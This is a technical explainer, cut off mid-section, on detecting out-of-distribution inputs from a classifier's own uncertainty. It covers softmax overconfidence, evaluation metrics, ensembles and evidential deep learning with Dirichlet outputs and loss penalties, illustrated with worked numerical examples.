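# Out-of-distribution detection from a network's own uncertainty, with and without OOD training examples

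## Unfamiliar inputs, and how a network's uncertainty is used to detect them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a trained model is in use, inputs that come from a different distribution than its training data. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of the classes it was trained on, even if the picture shows something that belongs to none of them. A detector adds an OOD score to each prediction and a rule for when the score is too high to accept the prediction. The score can come from many parts of a network. Some networks output a measure of how much support there is for each prediction, which provides the score, and several of them learn to do this from in-distribution data alone.

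Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, use a handwritten 1 to illustrate how a network can assign high probability to a wrong answer when the input is unfamiliar. They trained LeNet, a small image network, on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and then gradually rotated the 1 counterclockwise through 180 degrees. At small angles, the network classified it correctly with high probability. It classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, still with quite high probability. Mistakes were to be expected because the network had no sideways digits to learn from, but the high probability is a problem because anyone who reads only the output cannot tell the sideways 1 from an ordinary 2.

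The cause is the last step of the classifier. The network computes a logit zₖ for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of (1, −4, −4) and of (11, 6, 6) both give the first class a probability of 98.7%, although every logit is 10 higher in the second case. The probabilities must also sum to one over the known classes, so the network can't assign any probability to "none of these". A softmax probability of 98.7% therefore means that the first class fits much better than the other two, but it doesn't show whether that class fits well.

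Overconfidence can become extreme far from the training data. Most modern image classifiers use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. This makes the logits piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into finitely many regions and every logit is a linear function plus a constant within each region. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost every input x, the softmax probability of the leading class tends to 1 as x is multiplied by larger and larger factors. The scaled input eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at its own constant rate, so the gaps between logits grow without limit. The theorem assumes that no two classes share the same linear part in a region, which is a very weak condition. It does not apply directly to images, whose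 pixel values have an upper limit.

A network's confidence far from its training data depends on its architecture. Hein and colleagues also show that a radial basis function network, whose output depends on the distance to stored training points, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from those points. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class of a suitable form also prevents arbitrarily high confidence, and that in a ReLU network this class comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the training data. These results concern only such distant inputs, so they don't cover a letter that looks rather like a digit.

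Softmax probabilities are still of some use. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). In its experiments, a digit classifier gave random noise a mean top probability of 91%, and typeface letters 92%. But in about 85% of random pairs of one digit and one letter, the digit had the higher top probability. A detector only needs to put inputs in a useful order, so it can use these probabilities even when they are badly wrong as measures of confidence.

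### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) remark in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering 40 methods, that earlier work never formally stated how different the second distribution has to be. Their definition requires almost complete separation. For any share δ below 1, some region must hold more than δ of the OOD probability and a vanishing amount of the ID probability.

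This definition uses the joint probability of inputs and labels, so an input from a new class is always OOD, however closely it resembles inputs from a known class. For example, the letter I is OOD for a digit classifier even when someone writes it exactly like a 1. A detector receives only the pixels, so no detector can catch every input that is OOD by this definition.

Researchers therefore call OOD inputs near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they plainly differ from it. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle), Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near-OOD, and house numbers, handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. This sorting by meaning does not work for the thousand varied classes of ImageNet-1K, so they group the OOD datasets by how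 difficult they are for existing detectors. The line between near and far is partly a convention. Zhang and colleagues class the dataset OpenImage-O as far-OOD for ImageNet-1K, whereas *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) lists it as near-OOD.

Inputs can differ from the training data without belonging to a new class, for example when they come from a new camera, contain sensor noise, or are drawings instead of photographs. This is usually called covariate shift, while a change to new classes is called semantic shift. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) found no agreement in the literature on how to treat covariate-shifted inputs. Some experiments left them out and others counted them as OOD. Zhang and colleagues count them as ID, reasoning that a blurry dog is still a dog and a good classifier should recognise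 it.

The correct label for the sideways 1 is still 1, so under the rule for blurry dogs it is an ID input, and a detector that flags it has made an error. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes two positions. In new-class detection, the detector should accept every input from a known class, whatever its condition. In failure detection, it should accept an input under changed conditions only if the classifier gets it right, so it should accept the 1 at 10 degrees and reject it at 80. Failure detection seems more sensible for someone running a mail sorter, but most benchmarks measure new-class detection, and a detector tuned for one can score poorly on the other.

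Uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a hurried loop of the pen may be a 0 or a 6, and more labelled digits would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data should reduce it. A network unsure about the sideways 1, for instance, could learn to read it by training on rotated digits. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* that high epistemic uncertainty often arises when an input differs a good deal from the training data, which is why OOD detection looks for that kind. Softmax output mixes the two. Probabilities of 0.5 for "0" and 0.5 for "6" can come from a familiar but ambiguous digit or from a letter the network has no basis for classifying, and a detector that flags low top probabilities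 will flag both.

### From a score to a decision

To detect OOD inputs, the system computes an OOD score s(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. If s(x) is below λ, the system accepts the input and keeps the prediction. Otherwise, it refers the input elsewhere, for instance to another sensor or a person. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code and passes those with uncertain predictions to a person.

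ID data are enough to set the threshold λ. To accept about 95% of ID inputs, an operator can compute scores for 1,000 ID inputs that were not used in training and place λ just above the 950th lowest score. About 95% of future ID inputs will then score below λ, as long as they come from the same distribution.

The calculation does not show what share of OOD inputs the detector will catch. That is the share whose scores lie above λ, and it depends on which OOD inputs turn up. The same threshold might catch nearly all random noise and miss most letters. Measuring the share requires a sample of OOD inputs, and the result holds only for inputs like those in the sample. Many detectors also have settings to tune, so a method can avoid OOD data in training and still depend on it for tuning. Zhang and colleagues tune on a small set of OOD images whose classes do not overlap with the test classes,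 and they criticise earlier studies for tuning on the test images themselves.

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold λ varies. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, with ties counting half. For example, if three ID inputs have scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs have scores 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, there are nine pairs to compare. The OOD score of 0.2 is higher than one ID score, while 0.7 and 0.9 are each higher than all three. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is 0.78. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an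 AUROC of 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel's result for digits and letters is an AUROC of 0.85.

AUROC takes no account of how rare OOD inputs are, which can matter a great deal in practice. Among 10,000 inputs of which 100 are OOD, a detector that catches 80% of the OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 575 flags, only 80 of them correct. The AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, does depend on how rare OOD inputs are. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD (here 80 out of 575), and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. In the six-score example, precision is 1 at the first OOD input down the ranking, 1 at the second, and 3/5 at the third, which has two ID inputs above it. Their average, a common way to compute the AUPR, is 0.87. Replacing each ID input with ten copies that have the same score leaves the AUROC at 0.78 but lowers the AUPR to 0.71.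 It also lowers the chance level from 0.5 to 0.09, because, as *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (2020) points out, a random detector has an AUPR equal to the share of positive examples. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the proportions of ID and OOD inputs in the test set and which class counts as positive.

The third common measure, the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, does fix a threshold. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) sets λ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then counts the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts. An operator who sets the threshold from ID inputs alone would face this error rate. The example's three ID inputs are too few to set a 95% threshold, but a threshold that accepts all three also accepts the OOD input at 0.2, a rate of one in three. Zhang and colleagues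 treat OOD as the positive class, so their "FPR@95" is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, catching all three OOD inputs means flagging the ID inputs at 0.3 and 0.6, a rate of two in three. The AUROC is the same under both conventions.

All of these figures depend on the pair of datasets as much as on the detector. Using top softmax probability as the score and ImageNet-1K as the ID data, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.85 on far-OOD images and 0.76 on near-OOD images. The near-OOD figure fell to 0.61 when they added ID images under changed conditions to the test. With CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the AUROC was 0.80 on near-OOD images, which are supposed to be harder, and 0.78 on far-OOD images.

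### Uncertainty about the class probabilities

One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to make several predictions for the same input and check whether they disagree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains five networks by default, each from a different random starting point, and averages their predictions. If all five give 0.5 to "0" and 0.5 to "6", their agreement indicates that the digit is ambiguous. If some give 0.95 to "0" and others give 0.95 to "6", the average may be similar, but the predictions differ because the training data did not determine how to classify such an input. Gal and Ghahramani use only one network, with dropout, a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units. They leave dropout on after training and run the same input through the network many times.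 They too rotated a 1, and their network classified it as a 5 and then as a 7, but the outputs of 100 runs varied widely at the angles where it was classified as a 5.

The networks in an ensemble can agree even when an input is unfamiliar. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave letters to an ensemble trained on digits, its networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. An ensemble of five networks also takes five times the memory and computation of one. Dropout sampling keeps a single set of weights but needs perhaps ten or more forward passes (runs of the input through the network). These can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation. A method that gets its uncertainty from one forward pass avoids most of this extra memory and computation, which helps when a system has to respond quickly or run on small hardware.

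For a single network to replace an ensemble, its output has to describe the spread of the ensemble's predictions. An ensemble of five networks gives five predictions, each a point in the space of possible class probabilities. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over all such points, with one positive parameter per class, α₁ to α_K for K classes. Its density at a set of probabilities p₁ to p_K is proportional to the product of the terms pₖ^(αₖ − 1), where the probabilities are non-negative and sum to one. The sum of the parameters is the Dirichlet strength, S. The probability of class k has mean αₖ/S and variance αₖ(S − αₖ) / (S²(S + 1)), so for fixed means the distribution becomes more concentrated as S grows.

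Four cases with three classes show how the average and the spread can vary independently. The second and third use parameters from examples by Gao and colleagues.

| Parameters (α₁, α₂, α₃) | Strength S | Average probabilities | Standard deviation, class 1 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.24 | Any set of probabilities is equally plausible |
| (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.08 | The classes are about evenly matched |
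| (2, 1.2, 1.2) | 4.4 | 0.45, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.21 | Class 1 leads, on little support |
| (20, 12, 12) | 44 | 0.45, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.07 | Class 1 leads, on ten times as much |

A network that outputs the α values can distinguish the first row from the second, and the third from the fourth, whereas a softmax classifier cannot because it outputs only a single set of probabilities. An ambiguous digit should get a high S with balanced parameters, and an unfamiliar input a low S, so the detector can use K/S, known as vacuity, as its OOD score. Sensoy and colleagues trained LeNet this way, with each parameter equal to the evidence for a class plus one. When the sideways 1 was rotated past about 50 degrees, its class probabilities fell sharply and the uncertainty rose. This is the desired behaviour, but the demonstration uses only one image. The network has to learn to give unfamiliar inputs a small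 S, because the Dirichlet formula does not ensure it. If the training data are all familiar, training does not directly teach the network what to output for other inputs.

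## Classifiers that output evidence for each class

Evidential deep learning (EDL) trains one network to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution in a single forward pass. Sensoy and colleagues build such a network by changing an ordinary classifier in two places, the last layer and the loss function. In the last layer, they replace softmax with a function that never returns a negative number, such as ReLU. They treat the K results as evidence, e₁ to e_K, one amount for each class, and compute everything else from them:

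- The Dirichlet parameter for class k is αₖ = eₖ + 1.
- The Dirichlet strength S is therefore the total evidence plus K.
- The belief in class k is bₖ = eₖ/S.
- The vacuity is u = K/S.
- The predicted probability of class k is p̂ₖ = (eₖ + 1)/S, the mean of the Dirichlet distribution.

Their example has ten classes. If the network outputs 40 units of evidence for the first class and none for the others, then S = 40 + 10 = 50. The belief in the first class is 40/50 = 0.8, and the vacuity is 10/50 = 0.2. The predicted probability is 41/50 = 0.82 for the first class and 0.02 for each of the others. If the network outputs no evidence, S is 10, the vacuity is 1, and each class has a probability of 0.1.

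The new layer keeps information that softmax discards. For example, softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of (1, −4, −4) and (11, 6, 6). ReLU turns the first set into evidence of (1, 0, 0), with a vacuity of 3/4 = 0.75, and the second into (11, 6, 6), with a vacuity of 3/26 ≈ 0.12. The predicted probability of the first class is 0.50 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. It is low in the second case because the other two classes also have substantial evidence. Vacuity does not measure this conflict, but a separate measure, dissonance, does.

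### Where the formulas come from

Dempster–Shafer theory lets someone assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. For example, belief assigned to the whole set of ten digits means "it is some digit, but I do not know which". Subjective logic builds on this theory and, for a classifier, uses one belief for each class and one amount, the vacuity, for the whole set of classes. The beliefs and the vacuity always sum to one.

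Subjective logic also has a rule for converting beliefs into a Dirichlet distribution, using a base rate for each class and a prior weight W. The base rate is the class's probability before any evidence, and W sets how much the base rates count relative to the evidence. EDL gives every class a base rate of 1/K and sets W = K, so each Dirichlet parameter is the evidence for that class plus one. The predicted probability of a class is its belief plus an equal share of the vacuity, or 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82 in the example.

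Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, object that subjective logic does not require W = K. With W = K and 100 classes, a network that outputs 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the others gives that class a probability of only 101/200, or about 0.5. They replace the added 1 with an adjustable number λ, so that W = λK. Setting λ to 0.1 would raise this probability to 0.91. They choose λ on a validation set and get 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.

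Vacuity also depends on the number of classes. Forty units of evidence give a vacuity of 0.2 with ten classes and 0.71 with a hundred, so the same vacuity can reflect different amounts of evidence in different classifiers. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) shows that detection scores can mislead when the number of classes differs between the ID and OOD inputs.

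The choice of function for the last layer also matters. If all the logits for an input are negative, ReLU's output and slope are zero for every class, so that input cannot change the network's weights during training. Chen and colleagues use softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), which is always positive and grows roughly in proportion to z when z is large. The exponential function is another option, but it grows so fast that one class tends to dominate. With exponential evidence and λ = 0, the EDL formula for p̂ₖ reduces to softmax. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, replacing softmax with the softplus version of p̂ₖ, while keeping an ordinary loss, improved OOD detection by more than 4%. Some of EDL's advantage over softmax may therefore come from the output layer alone.

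### Three ways to fit the evidence to the labels

The training data contain a label for each input but not the amount of evidence the network should output for each class. The network has to learn these amounts from a loss that compares its Dirichlet distribution with the label. Sensoy and colleagues derive three such losses. In the formulas below, c is the labelled class.

The first is the negative log of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the label after averaging over the Dirichlet distribution. It equals log S − log α_c. Since α_c/S is the predicted probability of the labelled class, this is ordinary cross-entropy applied to p̂.

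The second averages the cross-entropy itself over the Dirichlet distribution. The cross-entropy for class probabilities p is −log p_c, and its average is ψ(S) − ψ(α_c). Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers.

The third is the expected squared error. Let yₖ be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The loss is the average of Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)² over the Dirichlet distribution. The average of pₖ² equals the square of its mean plus its variance, so the loss splits into two sums:

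Σₖ (yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + Σₖ p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(S + 1)

The first sum is the error of the predicted probabilities, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. The table shows all three losses for the ten-class example.

| Evidence | Marginal likelihood | Expected cross-entropy | Squared error: error term | Squared error: variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for the labelled class | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.036 | 0.006 |
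| None | 2.30 | 2.83 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 40 for a wrong class | 3.91 | 4.48 | 1.64 | 0.006 |

Every loss is lower when the network outputs no evidence than when it outputs strong evidence for a wrong class. Training therefore encourages low evidence on inputs the network would otherwise get wrong, but only if those inputs are in the training data.

Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared error because the other two losses produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results in their trials. They left the explanation to future work. They proved that the error term is always larger than the variance term, so fitting the labels takes priority over reducing the variance. They also proved that the error falls when the labelled class gains evidence, and when the wrong class with the most evidence loses some. They add a penalty on misleading evidence, which the network might otherwise keep as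 long as the labelled class has more.

Chen and colleagues object to the variance term because it is smallest when the Dirichlet distribution shrinks to a single point, which takes unlimited evidence. They argue that the term makes the network overconfident and removes the spread that EDL is supposed to represent. But the error term has a similar effect, because p̂_c reaches 1 only as the evidence grows without limit. With ten classes and a lot of evidence, all of it for the correct class, the variance term makes up only about a sixth of the loss. Removing it weakens the pressure towards more evidence but does not end it.

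They tested a version with adjustable λ and no variance term on networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ID as the positive class, its average AUPR over six OOD datasets was 0.837, compared with 0.823 for standard EDL and 0.845 for an ensemble of five ordinary networks. The gain over standard EDL is modest, since results varied by about 0.01 between training runs. The ensemble did slightly better but used five times the compute.

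### The 2018 experiments

Sensoy and colleagues compared EDL with a softmax network, dropout sampling, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over their weights instead of one value for each. All were versions of LeNet. On MNIST, EDL classified 99.3% of the test digits correctly, and the other methods scored between 99.1% and 99.5%.

A harder test used a larger LeNet trained on only five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes: dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. EDL correctly classified 83% of the test images from these classes, compared with 76% for the softmax network, 79% for the ensemble, and 84% for both dropout and the best Bayesian network. Changing the output layer and loss evidently did not reduce accuracy. The EDL figures even count predictions with zero evidence as errors, although these could also be treated as declining to answer.

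The OOD inputs were letters from the notMNIST dataset for the digit networks, and images from the five unused classes for the CIFAR-10 networks: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer. For every input, the researchers computed the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σₖ p̂ₖ log p̂ₖ. With ten classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log 10, or about 2.30, when all classes are equal. They plotted the share of OOD inputs at or below each level of entropy. A good method's curve stays low until close to the maximum entropy, because most OOD inputs should have nearly equal class probabilities. EDL's curve was clearly the best in both tests.

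The team also tested images that they had altered slightly to cause mistakes. Dropout classified more of the altered digits correctly than any other method, but it was overconfident in its wrong answers. EDL's wrong answers had high entropy. The team left the ensemble out of this comparison because its training had included altered images.

These results are weaker evidence for vacuity than they may seem, because all the comparisons with other methods used entropy. The researchers chose it for fairness, because the other methods have no vacuity. But entropy depends only on the predicted probabilities. With ten classes, zero evidence for every class and 100 units for every class both give the maximum entropy of 2.30, while the vacuity is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. The curves therefore cannot show whether EDL separates unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. They also cover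 only OOD inputs, so a network that gave high entropy to every input would produce an excellent curve. An AUROC would have included the ID inputs, but the paper does not report one.

### Vacuity compared with the top probability

Chen and colleagues later compared vacuity with the highest predicted probability as scores for detecting OOD inputs. They trained a standard EDL network on CIFAR-10 and computed both scores from the same outputs. The two AUPRs differed by no more than 0.0002 on any of the six OOD datasets.

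The formulas suggest why. If all the evidence is for one class, the other K − 1 classes each have a probability of 1/S. The highest probability then falls short of 1 by (K − 1)/S, which is the vacuity multiplied by (K − 1)/K, so the two scores rank inputs in the same order and give the same AUPR. The network was close to this case on ID test images, where over 99% of the evidence was for the correct class, so its vacuity added little information beyond its highest probability.

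Vacuity and the top probability can give different results when a network spreads its evidence more widely. Chen and colleagues also trained a version without the variance term or the penalty on misleading evidence. With house numbers as the OOD data, vacuity reached an AUPR of 0.90 and the top probability reached 0.88. With photographs of faces, the two were again nearly equal.

OOD inputs did not get zero evidence either. In the standard EDL network, they averaged 29 units of evidence, while ID test images averaged 285. These amounts give vacuities of 0.26 and 0.03, so a detector can use the difference. But 0.26 is far from 1, the vacuity that means "I do not know", and someone who read it literally would conclude that the network had plenty of support for its prediction.

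### Images with several labels

A Dirichlet distribution describes class probabilities that sum to one, so it suits inputs that belong to exactly one class. A street photograph may contain a person, a car and a dog, so its label probabilities don't have to sum to one. *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via evidential learning* (Aguilar, Raducanu and Radeva, 2025) uses a separate Beta distribution for each label. A Beta distribution is a Dirichlet distribution with two classes, here "present" and "absent".

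Their network has two outputs per label, used as the parameters α for presence and β for absence. The function in its last layer keeps both above 1. The predicted probability that the label applies is α/(α + β), and the loss is the expected cross-entropy, averaged over labels. The researchers call α and β positive and negative evidence, without first subtracting 1 from each.

Vacuity for a single label would be a poor OOD score here. It is low whenever α + β is large, which includes the case of strong evidence that the label is absent. An image with strong evidence against every label has low vacuity throughout, even though it shows nothing the network can recognise. Aguilar and colleagues therefore use scores that treat the two kinds of evidence differently:

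- The maximum-evidence score is 1/α for the label with the largest α. It is high when no label has much positive evidence.
- The summed-evidence score is the number of labels divided by the sum of all the α values. It is high when positive evidence is scarce across all labels.

Each score has a counterpart for negative evidence, which rises with β, and a combined version that averages the two. The researchers trained networks on three datasets of everyday photographs, PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, and took OOD images from ImageNet-22K. They compared their scores with existing ones, including the largest logit and JointEnergy, which sums a score from each label's logit.

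| AUROC | PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.871 |
| Maximum evidence, positive only | 0.880 | 0.872 | 0.871 |
| Maximum evidence, combined | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.697 |
| JointEnergy | 0.909 | 0.915 | 0.883 |
| Summed evidence, combined | 0.913 | 0.919 | 0.886 |

The first two rows are almost identical because α always rises with its logit, so both scores rank images the same way. Summing over labels helps much more than changing from logits to evidence. The combined summed-evidence score beats JointEnergy on all three datasets, but by only 0.003 to 0.005.

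That small gain comes from negative evidence, which is not always reliable. On NUS-WIDE, the summed negative-evidence score alone had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance, and adding it to the maximum-evidence score lowered the latter's AUROC from 0.871 to 0.697. Aguilar and colleagues suspect that the network had not learned negative evidence well on this dataset, where its classification was also weakest. They weighted positive and negative evidence equally in all experiments. Other weights would have improved the results, but the best weight differed between datasets, and OOD images are needed to find it.

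### Adding evidence to a pretrained network

EDL normally requires training a network with its special loss from the start, which takes a lot of compute for large models. It takes less compute to freeze a trained classifier and add a small network, or head, that estimates the evidence. The original predictions can then stay unchanged.

*Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks* (Yu, Li et al., 2025) does this for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The frozen classifier provides class probabilities p̃ₖ and an internal representation of each node. The head takes the representation as input and outputs one number, the total evidence E. The Dirichlet parameters are αₖ = (K + E)p̃ₖ, so the head affects only the total strength, K + E, which is divided among the classes in proportion to the classifier's probabilities.

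When trained only on the expected cross-entropy loss, the head tended to give high evidence to both ID and OOD nodes. More evidence lowers the loss when the classifier is right about a training node, and training includes no OOD nodes to push the evidence down. Yu and colleagues prove for a simplified two-class case that a head can approach the lowest possible loss while ignoring its input. Such a head gives every node the same amount of evidence, and that amount keeps growing as the loss falls, so its vacuity cannot separate OOD nodes from ID ones.

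They add two terms to the loss. One makes a hidden layer of the head match the Dirichlet parameters, so that the head retains information about the classes. The other uses the classifier's top probability r as a rough guide to whether a node is ID. It pulls the evidence up towards 100 and down towards 0, with the downward pull weighted by (1 − r)/r. On its own, this term is smallest when the evidence equals 100r, so it trains the head partly to reproduce the top softmax probability, the score that evidence was meant to improve on.

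Yu and colleagues left certain classes out of the training labels and used nodes from those classes as OOD inputs. On a large citation graph, the AUROC was about 0.67 for the plain head, 0.77 with the first extra term and 0.84 with both. Over eight graphs and several choices of left-out classes, the plain head had an average rank of 9.2 among 14 methods, and the head with both terms had the best average, 3.8. Spreading each node's vacuity to its neighbours improved the average rank of EDL trained from scratch from 9.5 to 4.9. Much of the benefit in graphs can therefore come from the links between nodes.

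The full version still uses some OOD data. Yu and colleagues set the weights of the two extra terms using one of the OOD detection tasks, then kept them for the others. The extra terms also cover all nodes in the graph, which may include unlabelled nodes from the left-out classes.

*Evidential Transformation Network* (Chun, Park and colleagues, 2026) rescales the logits of image classifiers and language models. Ordinary cross-entropy training does not determine how large the logits should be, so their size is an unreliable measure of evidence. A small head takes the last hidden layer as input and outputs a distribution over a positive scale factor A. The Dirichlet parameter for class k is softplus(Azₖ) plus a learned constant, where zₖ is the logit for that class, and the prediction averages over several draws of A. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order,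 so the classifier still chooses the same class. Extra draws take little compute because the large network runs only once.

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, they trained the classifier on 95% of the training images and the head on the other 5%. They scored OOD inputs by the top probability and by two measures of how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is. With house numbers as OOD data, the head's AUPR was 0.85 to 0.86 for all three scores, compared with 0.76 for a classifier fine-tuned with an EDL loss on the same 5%. An ensemble reached 0.84 using top probability. The fine-tuned classifier is a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues measured 0.82 for an EDL network of the same architecture trained from scratch, so some of the difference between the head and the fine-tuned classifier probably comes from fine-tuning on so few images.

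On ImageNet, the added head kept the classifier's accuracy at 80%, while fine-tuning with an EDL loss reduced it to 33%. The OOD sets were ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contain unusual photographs, sketches and artistic renderings of known ImageNet classes. They therefore test covariate shift, and a detector meant to find new classes should accept these images. Even on this test, Chun and colleagues got better results from the top probability than from the spread of the Dirichlet distribution. On sketches, the top probability had an AUPR of 0.75, compared with 0.67 to 0.68 for the two measures of spread.

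## Penalising conflicting evidence during training

An evidential network can classify an image correctly and still output a good deal of evidence for other classes. Researchers use the word "conflict" for several problems of this kind, which call for different measurements:

- Misleading evidence is evidence for a class other than the labelled one. Measuring it requires the label, so a loss function can penalise it during training, but a detector cannot use it on new inputs.
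- Dissonance is uncertainty from evidence split between several classes. It depends only on the network's output, so a detector can compute it for any input.
- Disagreement between copies means that the network gives different evidence for slightly altered versions of one input. Measuring it takes several forward passes.

An input can have one of these problems without the others. Suppose a digit classifier outputs 40 units of evidence for "0" on a clear 6, and none for any other digit. All 40 units are misleading, but the dissonance is zero. If it instead outputs 20 units for "0" and 20 for "6", only 20 units are misleading and the dissonance is 0.8. In both cases the network may give the same answer for every altered copy of the image.

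### The penalty on misleading evidence

Sensoy and colleagues illustrate the need for a penalty with a pattern that several digits share. A network may learn that a large circle is evidence for "0", but some 6s contain the same circle and so also produce evidence for "0". Giving the circle less weight would lower the loss on those 6s but raise it on the 0s. If there are few such 6s, the total loss is lower when the network keeps the misleading evidence. It may still classify the 6s correctly if they produce more evidence for "6". But the researchers wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for any input that the network cannot classify correctly.

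They therefore add a penalty to the loss for each training input. It takes three steps to compute:

1. Set the Dirichlet parameter of the labelled class to 1, which removes the evidence for that class, and keep the other parameters. Call the new parameters α̃ₖ and their sum S̃.
2. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of this new Dirichlet distribution from the uniform one, whose parameters are all 1. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only if they are identical.
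3. Multiply the result by a weight, min(1, t/10), where t is the number of the current epoch. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

The weight rises over the first ten epochs and then stays at 1. If it were 1 from the start, the penalty could remove all evidence from misclassified images before the network had learned to classify them.

The KL divergence in the second step is

log[Γ(S̃) / (Γ(K) Πₖ Γ(α̃ₖ))] + Σₖ (α̃ₖ − 1)[ψ(α̃ₖ) − ψ(S̃)]

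where ψ is the digamma function and Γ is the gamma function, which equals (n − 1)! for a whole number n. As an example, take three classes and parameters (9, 1, 5). If class 1 is correct, the first step changes the 9 to 1 and leaves (1, 1, 5), with a sum of 7. The logarithm is log[6!/(2! × 4!)] = log 15 = 2.71. Only class 3 contributes to the sum, and its share is 4 × [ψ(5) − ψ(7)] = −4 × (1/5 + 1/6) = −1.47. The penalty is 2.71 − 1.47 = 1.24. The table gives the result for each possible label.

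| Correct class | Parameters after step 1 | Misleading evidence | Penalty at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 5) | 4 | 1.24 |
| 2 | (9, 1, 5) | 12 | 1.77 |
| 3 | (9, 1, 1) | 8 | 2.12 |

The penalty is highest when class 3 is correct, although there is more misleading evidence when class 2 is correct. The KL divergence measures distance from a uniform distribution, so it penalises evidence concentrated in one wrong class more than evidence divided between two.

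The penalty matters because the marginal-likelihood loss, which fits the labels, does little to reduce misleading evidence once there is a lot of it. Suppose there are ten classes, with 40 units of evidence for one wrong class and none for the others. Removing one unit lowers the marginal-likelihood loss by only about 0.02, but it lowers the penalty by about 0.18.

Evidence for the correct class is not penalised. If class 1 is correct, the parameters (9, 1, 5) and (900, 1, 5) have the same penalty of 1.24, because the first step replaces both the 9 and the 900 with 1. But the second set fits the label much better, with a predicted probability of 0.99 for class 1 instead of 0.60. The combined loss therefore sets no upper limit on evidence for the correct class. It also lets the network compensate for misleading evidence by adding evidence for the correct class instead of removing the misleading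 evidence.

### Why low evidence in training may not carry over

The penalty uses no OOD inputs, so it can help OOD detection only indirectly. In the circle example, every 6 that produces evidence for "0" now adds to the loss. The network can avoid this by requiring more than a circle before it outputs evidence for "0". The letter P also contains a closed loop but lacks the other features of a 0, so a network trained with the penalty should output less evidence for "0" when given a P.

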